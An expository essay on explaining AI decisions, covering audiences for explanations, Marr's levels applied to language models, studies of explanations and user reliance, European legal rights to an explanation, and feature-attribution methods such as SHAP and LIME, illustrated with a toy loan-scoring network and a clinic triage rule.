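| Person | Main question | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as a bank teller | What? | How to enter the data and which output to pass on |
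| Decision-maker in the back office | Why? | What level of financial risk the output indicates |
| Applicant | Why? | Which facts about them contributed to the decision |
| Examiner, such as a regulator | Why? | Whether the model associates risk with, for example, a foreign place of birth |
| Developer | How, and sometimes where? | Which internal variables to change, and where the hardware processes them |

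The teller may only need to know which date format the model expects. If the year comes first, the teller must enter a birth date of 3 April 1985 as 19850403. Someone who types 03041985 has entered the right date and the right number of digits, but the score will be meaningless. The teller can avoid this mistake without knowing how age affects risk.

Suppose the model then returns 0.794. The teller only has to pass the number on, but the decision-maker must know that it indicates a relatively high risk. Zednik treats interpreting the score as part of a why-question because it relates the output to something in the world. But interpreting a score seems closer to reading a label than to explaining why the function is appropriate, since a decision-maker could know that 0.794 means "high risk" without knowing whether applicants with that score usually default.

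Zednik suggests that any right applicants have to an explanation under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, would cover the factors behind a decision, such as a low income, but not how the model represents those factors or calculates the result. He reasons that applicants own their data, while the data structures and processes belong to the company. Lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR contains such a right.

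The match between people and questions is only approximate. Developers also need to know what a model does before deciding what to change. Zednik assigns why-questions to examiners in his main discussion, but in his conclusion he groups examiners with developers as people who ask how a system works. Both assignments are reasonable, since a regulator might first ask whether a model discriminates and then need to know how it does so to judge a proposed repair.

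### Looking out at the environment

Zednik argues that for several of these people, making a system transparent means "looking out" at the environment in which it learned and operates, although the phrase "black box" suggests looking inside. A customer who wants to know why the cash register adds prices, for example, will learn nothing from its wiring.

His main example is an old, probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learns to distinguish photographs of enemy tanks from photographs of friendly ones. It does well only because the friendly tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. A list of its correct answers would describe what the network does, but explaining why it gives those answers requires knowing about the difference in weather.

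Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no primary source for it. The versions contradict each other about whether the network detected clouds, the angle of the shadows or differences in film development. Branwen thinks the story probably began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, about research that had avoided the problem. The story is therefore no evidence that such failures happen. A better example is the chest X-ray network that Rudin describes, which had picked up on the word "portable".

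As a thought experiment, the tank story also shows a limit to looking out. Studying the photographs could reveal that the weather always matched the type of tank, but not whether the network detected clouds or recognised enemy tanks, because either kind of network would give the same answers on those photographs. An investigator could find out by testing the network on pictures of friendly tanks under cloud. Another option is a heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the output and might highlight the sky. One heatmap method that Zednik recommends for why-questions calculates these contributions from the network's activations and weights, so it involves looking inside.

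Zednik is right that the answer to a why-question is about tanks, weather or borrowers, and a person can understand it without learning about hidden units. But finding and checking the answer may still require experimenting on the model or inspecting its internals.

### Three meanings of "level"

Marr's levels are one use of a very common metaphor. Craver (2015), in *Levels*, lists many others, including levels of size, organisation, processing and scientific theory. He warns that the metaphor changes subtly from one context to the next, which makes it hard to tell which features carry over. Discussions of explanation in AI often mix up three meanings:

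- the kind of question, as in Marr's and Zednik's schemes
- the kind of audience, from people without technical training to specialists
- the grain of mechanism, meaning the size of the parts in the explanation, from a single weight to a whole system

For any two senses of "level", an explanation can be high-level in one and low-level in the other. The levels therefore don't form a single scale with the public and a system's general purpose at the top, and engineers and tiny physical parts at the bottom.

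An applicant may want to know in which country the bank's computers process their data, because privacy laws differ between countries. This is a where-question, so it belongs to Marr's lowest level, but people need no technical training to ask it or understand the answer.

The kind of question an explanation answers is separate from the size of the parts it describes. A data centre's location is a fact about implementation, although the building is far larger than any part of a network. The hidden unit that approximately stores an earlier maximum in ARC's 432-parameter network is among that network's smallest parts, yet its role helps to answer a how-question. Mechanisms also come in many more sizes than there are questions in Marr's scheme. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, criticises Marr for overlooking how many mechanistic levels brains and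 computers have.

How detailed an explanation should be depends on its audience. A lawyer investigating discrimination in a linear model may need to know only the weight on a foreign place of birth. The engineer who maintains the model may be satisfied with an error rate for the whole system.

Marr's levels also differ from the user, output and internal levels of explanation. An output-level explanation of why Network A refused an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3 could include answers to all four of Zednik's questions. The score was 2, which is below the threshold (what). Past borrowers with such a small surplus may often have defaulted (why). The activations were 2 and 0 (how). If a faulty memory chip had corrupted the score, the explanation would have to mention the chip (where). A user-level explanation of how to correct a wrong debt figure, however, describes the lender's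 procedures and answers none of the four questions. Internal explanations correspond most closely to how-questions, but the match depends on where one draws the line between an algorithm and its implementation.

### Marr's levels and language models

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes studying language models with methods from cognitive science, arranged by Marr's levels. It begins at the computational level because developers know exactly what they first trained these models to do, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It describes work by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned that such a model should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this ought to make no difference.

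They tested the prediction on several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in writing. When it had to decode a message in a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% for probable sentences and 13% for improbable sequences of words. These results are weak evidence about current models, but they illustrate an explanation based on something outside the model, in this case the text people write. Researchers could use it to predict where errors would occur without knowing the steps GPT-4 used to count.

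The example also shows a difficulty in applying Marr's computational level to language models. A cash register has one obvious task, but GPT-4's user wanted it to count, whereas it was initially trained to predict text. An accuracy of 17% is a clear failure at counting but unsurprising in a system that learned to predict text. A computational explanation of a language model therefore has to specify the task.

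At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues rely on behavioural experiments, as psychologists do with people. When researchers asked language models to rate the similarity of musical notes, the ratings fell as the notes got further apart but rose again at an octave, as human ratings do. In another experiment, GPT-4 was asked to associate words with the names Julia and Ben, and it often linked Julia with "home", "parent" and "wedding", and Ben with "office", "management" and "salary". Yet when researchers asked it directly whether women are bad at management, it advised against stereotyping. Such experiments can uncover associations that a direct question would miss, and they work on models whose weights are secret. They are weaker evidence about procedures, since networks A and B would do equally well on every behavioural test but calculate their scores differently.

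For Ku and colleagues, the implementational level covers artificial neurons and the circuits they form, which are groups of connected parts that together carry out a task. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) divides the subject similarly and uses deception as an example. Its computational questions include what would count as lying for an AI system and what function lying serves. The algorithmic question is how a model represents the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and the implementational question is which parts of the model support this behaviour. According to the paper, most research has concentrated on implementation, leaving the computational level relatively unexplored.

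### Disagreement about the boundaries

Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, accepts that Marr's scheme is useful but calls it a "leaky abstraction" when people apply it to language models. Programmers use this term for a simplification that fails to hide the details it should. Angelou objects that the boundaries between the levels are usually a choice, which whoever draws them has to justify. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, had already found the scheme promising but misleading as an analysis of cognitive systems in general.

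Circuits provide good evidence for Angelou's objection. Ku et al. and He et al. place them at the implementation level, while Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, place single neurons there and circuits at the algorithmic level. Keller and Eisenmann also write that people understand the substrate of language models, meaning computer hardware, very well. That is true of logic gates, but most artificial neurons still lack a good explanation, so logic gates and neurons cannot both be "the implementation" in the same sense.

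Marr's own criterion supports placing neurons and circuits above the implementational level, because the same algorithm can run on quite different physical devices. A clerk could calculate network A's scores with a pencil, using the same hidden units and weights as a computer chip, so the units and weights belong to the procedure rather than the device. However, networks A and B are two ways of carrying out one simple rule, "subtract debt from income", and in that sense each of them implements the rule.

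*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), which is mainly about brains, identifies the same ambiguity. "Implementing" can mean running an algorithm on a computational architecture, such as an arrangement of processors and memory, or it can mean building that architecture from physical materials. The paper therefore uses four levels instead of three. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper about assessing consciousness in AI, divides Marr's implementational level into three and renames his computational level "behavioural". Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

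Researchers can still use Marr's questions, but a claim such as "we understand the implementation of language models" is too vague to assess until its author says whether "implementation" means the chips or the circuits within the model.

### Whether the right level is still missing

Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, makes the stronger claim that researchers have not yet identified the level at which language models can be adequately described. He mainly criticizes the common description of these models as pattern-matching engines. He considers it accurate about the training objective but compares it to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but does not explain why rivers carve particular landscapes.

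Kelly finds three existing accounts inadequate. Treating a language model as a predictor of sequences leaves out its internal organisation. Treating it as a collection of circuits explains particular behaviours but not the whole system, just as a list of parts is not a theory of an engine. Treating it as something like a mind relies on its behaviour and lacks a mechanism. He thinks an adequate theory would have to explain:

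- why training a model to predict text produces such rich internal representations
- how local mechanisms combine to produce the model's overall behaviour
- how the representations affect the outputs
- why some internal structures appear suddenly during training

Kelly proposes describing language models as "large-scale representational compression systems", meaning that they encode the conceptual structure of human language in a compact form. He admits that this description only partly meets his requirements and does not yet adequately explain the sudden changes.

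Kelly's complaint about lists of parts is well founded. Keller and Eisenmann also conclude that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons. But Kelly also writes that "the algorithmic level exists" and that an adequate account of it is partly in view. If so, researchers have identified the level but still lack a complete theory of it.

Kelly could reply that his "middle level" is broader than Marr's algorithmic level because it has to connect the training objective, the internal organisation and the behaviour. A theory that connected them would be valuable, but it would link several levels instead of adding one. Marr already expected a full understanding of a complex system to link its levels of description, at least in principle.

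GPT-4's counting errors cast doubt on another of Kelly's assumptions, that one level of description is the right one for language models in general. The sequence-prediction account, which Kelly considers incomplete, was enough to predict that 29 would be harder than 30. Calling the model a compression system would not have improved the prediction without further assumptions about which numbers are common in text. A developer who wanted to repair the counting procedure would need to know how the model counted, and even an incomplete account of the relevant circuit could be more useful than a general theory of language models.

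## Explanations for the people who use a system

Nurses, loan officers and loan applicants rarely repair a model or study its circuits. They enter data into it, act on its outputs or live with the results. A user-level explanation succeeds if it makes them better at this, so the way to judge one is by what people can do once they have it. They should be better able to:

- predict how the system will respond to a new or corrected input
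- tell when to rely on an output and when to overrule it
- contest a decision
- get an error repaired

Network A refused the applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3. Suppose the lender tells her that it approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 3. She can work out that she would qualify if she paid off one unit of debt. If she actually owes only 2, she also knows that the lender refused her because its records were wrong. If the lender instead told her that an advanced system had considered her whole financial profile, she might feel just as well informed, but she could do nothing with the information.

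Questionnaires can easily measure whether people feel informed, but that feeling can be a poor guide to an explanation's other effects. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, yet the explanation made them significantly more confident.

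An explanation can also improve one ability on the list without changing another. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Martens and colleagues had a language model turn standard technical explanations into short narratives. The narratives helped readers understand the AI's reasoning much better, but did not affect whether their own decisions agreed with the AI's.

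### A rule that clinic staff can check

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines a system as explainable to the extent that it offers *affordances*, which are possibilities for action that people can use to check, coordinate and repair what is going on. For example, a field that a nurse can edit with a predictable result is an affordance. The paper is a philosophical argument based on invented scenarios, not a user study.

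Its main scenario is an urgent-care clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain to fast-track for a heart specialist the same day. The staff use this rule:

score = 1.0 × (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 × (elevated troponin) + 0.5 × (age over 65) − 1.0 × (clear non-cardiac cause)

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Each item counts as 1 if true and 0 if not, and the clinic fast-tracks anyone who scores at least 2.

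Priya, a nurse, enters the details of a patient who is over 65 and has an abnormal ECG. The troponin result has not arrived. The score is 1.0 + 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5, so the patient is not fast-tracked. When the result comes back elevated, Priya changes only that field, the score rises to 2.5, and the patient is fast-tracked. If Dana, the physician, asks why the decision changed, Priya can answer that the patient has an abnormal ECG and elevated troponin, and anyone in the clinic can check that answer.

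Later the clinic adds a chatbot. Staff paste in the same information, and it recommends fast-tracking, citing the patient's age and ECG and treating the troponin as uncertain. Dana asks what would reverse the recommendation, and the chatbot replies that a normal troponin result and a less worrying ECG might. When she asks about changing the troponin alone, it says that depends on the overall picture and it would still lean towards fast-tracking. Priya then enters the elevated result, and both the recommendation and the reasons change, but the staff cannot check these changes against a fixed set of factors.

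The chatbot's replies are fluent and medically sensible, but the staff can't rely on them to learn how an edit would change the model's output. Even if the reasons accurately described the model's calculation, Dana would not know what effect a normal troponin result would have. Pafla and colleagues accept that a chatbot might happen to describe such an effect correctly, but they object that nothing guarantees it.

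The clinic's rule is a good example, but it is harder to understand than it looks. Age never changes the outcome, although staff could reasonably expect its weight of 0.5 to decide some borderline cases. The other three items always add up to a whole number, so a patient who is below the threshold without the age term has at most 1, and being over 65 raises that to only 1.5. In effect, the rule fast-tracks patients who have an abnormal ECG, elevated troponin and no clear non-cardiac cause. A nurse who knew all four weights might still tell a 70-year-old, wrongly, that his age had helped to get him fast-tracked.

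The zero for troponin is also ambiguous, because Priya enters it both for a normal result and for one that hasn't arrived. Someone who didn't know this could take a score of 1.5 as reassuring when the most important test was still in the laboratory. Publishing the formula would solve neither problem, which supports judging an explanation by what people can predict. But staff could discover that age makes no difference by trying all sixteen combinations of the four fields, the kind of probing Pafla and colleagues want systems to allow.

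Staff could also probe the chatbot by submitting the same record twice with only the troponin changed, and that would tell them something about this patient. But a chatbot's answer can vary with the wording and between runs, so they would need to repeat the test many times, which is hardly practical with a patient waiting. A better design might use the language model to read the medical notes and fill in the four fields, and leave the decision to the rule. A nurse could then correct a field and see the score change. Pafla and colleagues allow for such combinations, but warn that the chatbot's text could obscure the rule.

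### Whether looking inside misses the point

Pafla and colleagues also criticise the search for explanations inside language models, partly because making sense of a large model takes experts, special tools and a great deal of work. They cite a method from the AI company Anthropic that gave interpretable results for only about 35% of prompts. A nurse could not use this method during a shift. Anthropic's researchers also had to group and name the model's internal features by hand, and people who do this risk mistaking their own categories for the model's.

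Their deeper objection is that users' understanding arises from what people do together with a system, so an account of the model's internals misses how that understanding forms. They illustrate this with another clinic, where patients take numbered tickets. The screen calls 7, then 9, then 31, 27 and 44. An AI assistant displays a notice that it has applied a triage override and lists factors such as higher risk. The patients keep arguing about whether their numbers mean anything, and the queue breaks down.

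A senior clerk announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that the ticket order will then resume. She also points to a banner that shows when an override is happening and which number comes next. She says nothing about how the assistant ranked anyone, but people now know what to expect and sit down again.

The scenario is convincing about queues, where the patients wanted to know whether the clinic still followed its own rule. No study of the assistant's internals could have told them that. But Dana asked what the model would do if one fact changed. That depends on the model, and examining its internals might reveal the answer.

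Users could then act on findings about a network's internal computation. The simple rule that the engineer found in network A's weights, for example, lets the loan officer predict the effect of any edit. In a concept bottleneck, a doctor can correct scores that are values inside the network. Both cases meet the criterion set by Pafla and colleagues, who concede the general point when they call editable intermediate representations a promising direction for larger models.

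Their objection to looking inside a model is therefore too strong as a general claim about explanation, but it is harder to answer for large language models. Network A is tiny, and engineers design a concept bottleneck around concepts that people already use. Benabdallah (2026), in *Interpretative Interfaces*, proposes something similar for models that were not designed around such concepts. Her interface would let people without technical training select a token, follow how its representation changes from layer to layer, and add notes, as medieval readers did in the margins of manuscripts. The prototype uses GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, and she plans to test it in workshops.

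But following a token would not be enough to answer Dana. She would need a control, labelled "troponin" for example, that changed the recommendation as its label led her to expect. Designers who want to build such a control from an internal finding have to show that it works on new patients as well as on the cases they used to make the finding. Researchers can test whether a control meets this demanding requirement.

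### Whether explanations improve decisions

Most experiments with users have focused on reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. People rely on a system appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Someone who accepts all the advice of a very accurate system may make good decisions, but they are complying with the system, not relying on it appropriately.

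An explanation can increase both good and bad reliance, and simple arithmetic shows which matters more. Suppose that an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right a fraction a of the time. If explanations raise people's agreement with its correct answers by C percentage points and with its wrong answers by W points, their accuracy changes by

a × C − (1 − a) × W

If an AI is right 70% of the time, a 7-point rise in how often users accept its wrong answers would exactly cancel out the benefit of a 3-point rise in how often they accept its correct ones.

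Early experiments used much simpler models than today's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used linear regression in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), which Pafla and colleagues cite as evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance. In the same year, Bansal and colleagues found that teams who saw an AI's explanations sometimes deferred to it blindly, according to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026).

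*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people in the United States each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional assistant called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared with real AI systems. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses included an explanation in the form of a paragraph of supporting details, and some included three clickable sources.

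| What participants saw | Agreed with Theta when it was right | Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | Participants' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages participants' accuracy on the questions Theta got right and their accuracy on the questions it got wrong. Explanations made participants agree with Theta more often in both cases, so they caused over-reliance. They also raised average accuracy by about 3 points, because agreement rose more when Theta was right. Sources did better on both counts, because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

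The participants' own ratings did not show this difference. When an answer came with an explanation, they rated its justification at 5.52 on a seven-point scale if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. Explanations also made them much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, with the share falling from 65.3% to 27.6% for wrong answers.

Some explanations did help people catch mistakes. In the response about Brazil, Theta answered "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. Participants agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers that had consistent explanations. The exact figures may not carry over to other tasks, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that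 most people got wrong in a pilot study.

Marusich and colleagues found that explanations did not improve accuracy. They asked 320 people to predict, from a table of facts, either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the other groups also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Each person judged 20 cases after some practice.

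The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. But people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. In an unplanned analysis, much of this increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. That would explain why relying more on a fairly accurate AI did not improve decisions. About 30% of participants outperformed the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive explanation, though the difference was not statistically significant.

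The results probably differed partly because the two kinds of explanation gave people different things to check. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote its explanations from facts about the student or worker already in the table, so readers got an argument but little new information. Kim and colleagues' participants got new facts, which could contradict the answer, and sometimes sources they could check. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and some took the presence of links as a sign that an answer was credible.

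In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to evaluate an AI system that judged whether claims from fact-checking websites were true. For each of eight claims, participants could open the two documents the system had used, without leaving the page. They then chose between using the system's verdict and doing more research. The researchers varied whether the verdict was correct, how certain the system was, and whether it came with an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the uncertainty or neither.

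Participants found the documents the most useful source of information in every condition, although they used them less when they also had an explanation. In trial sessions, people had concentrated so much on the documents that they neglected the AI's verdicts. The researchers therefore changed the task and added a five-minute limit to make participants pay attention to the AI. Participants still preferred the documents, which makes the finding more convincing.

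Another way to avoid over-reliance is not to show people the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants worked on 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI had got 76 wrong. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers improved people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, which was not statistically significant. The study did not find the same imbalance when participants helped the AI by answering smaller parts of a question without seeing its answers, which required them to use their own judgment.

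People can also rely on a system too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2025 systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance across systems that combine people and AI, though this varied a great deal with the context. Where people ignore good advice, an explanation that makes them follow it more often could be useful even if it also leads to some extra mistakes. The radiologists in Hatherley and colleagues' example became more accurate with highlighted X-rays, and Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment at an art festival in which explanations helped visitors decide which mushrooms to pick.

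These studies do not show that explanations generally improve or worsen decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that explanations based on features or rules often help no more than a prediction alone. In earlier work, some of the same researchers improved people's decisions by showing them how uncertain the model was. The most promising aids, such as sources, evidence and measures of uncertainty, help people judge an answer without having to trust the argument for it. However, most participants were not experts and used models that newer ones have since surpassed. People who follow a more accurate model's advice will be right more often, but the greater accuracy does not make the remaining mistakes easier to recognise.

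### What people can demand under European law

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know why the lender refused, and a company might prefer not to say. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, recognising "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result when a decision is fully automated and significantly affects someone.

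The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian woman, whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which refused to tell CK much about it, arguing that the method was a trade secret. The company did tell her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, which indicated that her credit was very good despite the refusal.

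An expert appointed by a Viennese court proposed that the company disclose the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert also proposed that the company provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could check the calculation.

The Court of Justice instead based its approach on the purpose of the explanation. The GDPR lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. A company must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how these led to the result. The company must do this even if the system is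 complex.

Merely handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail would not meet these requirements, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For example, the lender could tell the applicant whom network A refused that it would have approved her with a debt of 2 instead of 3. This is a *counterfactual* explanation, and there are several methods for calculating one. It explains a particular output, but the Court chose it because of what a user could do with it.

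The judgment comes close to Zednik's suggestion that applicants should learn which factors mattered but not how the model represents them. However, the words "actually applied" mean that a simple explanation also has to be true. CK could not have used a counterfactual to check this, and she had good reason to doubt what the company told her. The Court held that the company must explain any discrepancy between the assessment it sent her and the one behind the refusal. It also ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the affected person may see. An applicant can therefore get a short explanation while someone with more access and expertise checks the calculation behind it.

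Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right can also apply when a loan officer considers a score before refusing someone. The applicant might need to know whether the officer could overrule the score.

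The European Union's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the main rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, until 2 December 2027. It did not amend Article 86. According to a legal briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that were neither postponed nor already in force began to apply on 2 August 2026. On paper, these include the right to an explanation in Article 86.

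People may not be able to use the right in Article 86 yet, because it only covers high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Another provision exempts the operators of systems already in use when those rules take effect, unless the systems' designs change significantly after that. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) On a literal reading, these provisions would exclude every private lender's existing model for now, and would still exclude any whose design doesn't change significantly after December 2027. People refused automatically by such a model can still demand an explanation under the GDPR, but those refused by a loan officer who only consulted the model's score may have no equivalent right.

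## Explaining a particular output

A lender that must explain a refusal still has to choose which kind of explanation to give, because "Why did you refuse me?" has several reasonable answers. Researchers have developed methods for answering at least four versions of the question. The table applies them to the applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, whom network A refused.

| Method | Question | Answer for the refused applicant |
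|---|---|---|
| Attribution | How much did each input contribute to the score? | Income contributed +5 and debt −3, compared with having neither |
| Local surrogate | What simple rule matches the model for similar applicants? | An extra unit of income helps as much as an extra unit of debt hurts |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would have brought approval? | An income of 6 or a debt of 2 |
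| Training-data attribution | Which past loans led the model to score her this way? | Perhaps similar borrowers who defaulted, depending on the lender's records |

These are all output-level explanations, which researchers also call local. In *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, Lučić (2022) separates *model-agnostic* methods, which only require running the model, from *model-specific* methods, which use its internals. She finds it somewhat contradictory to interpret a model without looking at its internal processes, but accepts that some people, such as auditors, may not have access to them.

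### Dividing the score among the inputs

An attribution method gives each input a number for its contribution to an output. The number is always relative to a reference case, or *baseline*. If the baseline is an applicant with no income and no debt, whose score is 0, the refused applicant's income contributed +5 and her debt −3. These add up to 2, the difference between her score and the baseline's. Attributions that add up to this difference satisfy *completeness*.

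The calculation is easy because network A's score is a plain difference. In most models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so a method needs a rule for sharing out their joint effects. The best-known rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applies his formula to a model's inputs:

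φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, and d is the number of inputs. The sum (Σ) runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. An exclamation mark means a factorial, for example 3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.

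The Shapley value of input i is the average change in the output when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. With two inputs, there are two orders. If income is added first, the score rises from 0 to 5, and debt then lowers it to 2. If debt is added first, the score falls from 0 to −3, and income then raises it to 2. Income adds 5 and debt subtracts 3 in both orders, so their Shapley values are 5 and −3.

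Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution of this additive kind has a certain set of desirable properties. But computing it exactly requires considering every subset of the inputs, and a model with 130 inputs has about 10³⁹ subsets. Practical methods therefore sample some of the subsets, fit a weighted regression to them, or exploit the structure of a particular type of model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains these methods.

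The result also depends on which output the method divides among the inputs. Suppose the lender attributes the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. If income comes first, it turns a refusal into an approval, and debt then changes it back to a refusal. If debt comes first, neither input changes the decision. The averages are +½ for income and −½ for debt, so the two now look equally important.

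### Compared with whom?

An applicant with no income and no debt is an odd baseline. If the lender chose another, the contributions would change even though the model and the applicant stayed the same.

| Baseline | Its score | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No income and no debt | 0 | +5 | −3 |
| A comfortably approved applicant: income 8, debt 2 | 6 | −3 | −1 |
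| A barely approved applicant: income 6, debt 3 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| A barely approved applicant: income 5, debt 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

Income is the only factor in her favour in the first row and the main factor against her in the second. Every row is correct, because each compares her with a different person. But a lender that didn't want to discuss debt could choose the third row and truthfully report that debt contributed nothing.

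Shapley values also raise the problem of what it means for an input to be absent. A network can't run without a debt figure, so the method has to fill one in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common ways to do this. The *interventional* approach uses values from a reference group, whatever the other inputs are. The *conditional* approach uses only values that occur together with the inputs that are present. The two approaches agree only when the inputs are statistically independent.

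Suppose that half of all past applicants had an income of 5 and a debt of 3, and the other half had an income of 1 and a debt of 1. Their average score is 1. On the interventional approach, the applicant's income contributed +2 and her debt −1. On the conditional approach, we can infer from her debt of 3 that her income is 5 and her score is 2, which is above average. Income and debt then get +½ each, so debt appears to have helped her, although in network A it can only lower a score.

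The conditional figure correctly describes what her debt indicates about her score, but it would badly mislead her about whether to borrow more. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, the original definition of SHAP was the conditional one. The interventional approach suits her question better, but it runs the model on combinations that no past applicant had, such as an income of 1 and a debt of 3. This is harmless for network A, but a more flexible model could behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data.

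### A simple rule for similar cases

LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, replaces the model with a simpler one that only has to be right near the case in question. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the original model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the closest copies. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimizes

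L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model and x is the case to explain. The function πₓ(z) measures how close an altered copy z is to x. Ω(g) is the complexity of g, for example the number of nonzero weights in a linear model. The loss L measures how badly g matches f near x, usually as

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

with the sum running over the altered copies. For a photograph, the copies are versions with some patches greyed out, and g only receives information about which patches are present. For a loan, it's simpler to alter the numbers.

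Take nine applicants, with incomes of 4, 5 or 6 and debts of 2, 3 or 4, and give them equal weight. Network A approves three of them. If f is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the best-fitting linear model is

g = ⅓ + ⅓ × (income − 5) − ⅓ × (debt − 3)

The weights on income and debt are equal and opposite, as they should be. If the lender counts any value of g above ½ as an approval, g reproduces all nine decisions.

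This success depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If the altered copies differed from the applicant by less than half a unit in income and in debt, network A would refuse all of them, and the best-fitting g would be 0 everywhere. LIME's output would then indicate that neither input mattered, which is true of changes that small but absurd as an explanation of the refusal.

LIME has been most persuasive in exposing mistakes. In the best-known example, Ribeiro and his colleagues used it on a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. The explanations highlighted the snow in the background rather than the animals, because the wolves in the training photographs usually stood in snow. A developer who saw this would not need to understand any of the network's layers to expect failures on photographs with different backgrounds.

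### The smallest change that would alter the result

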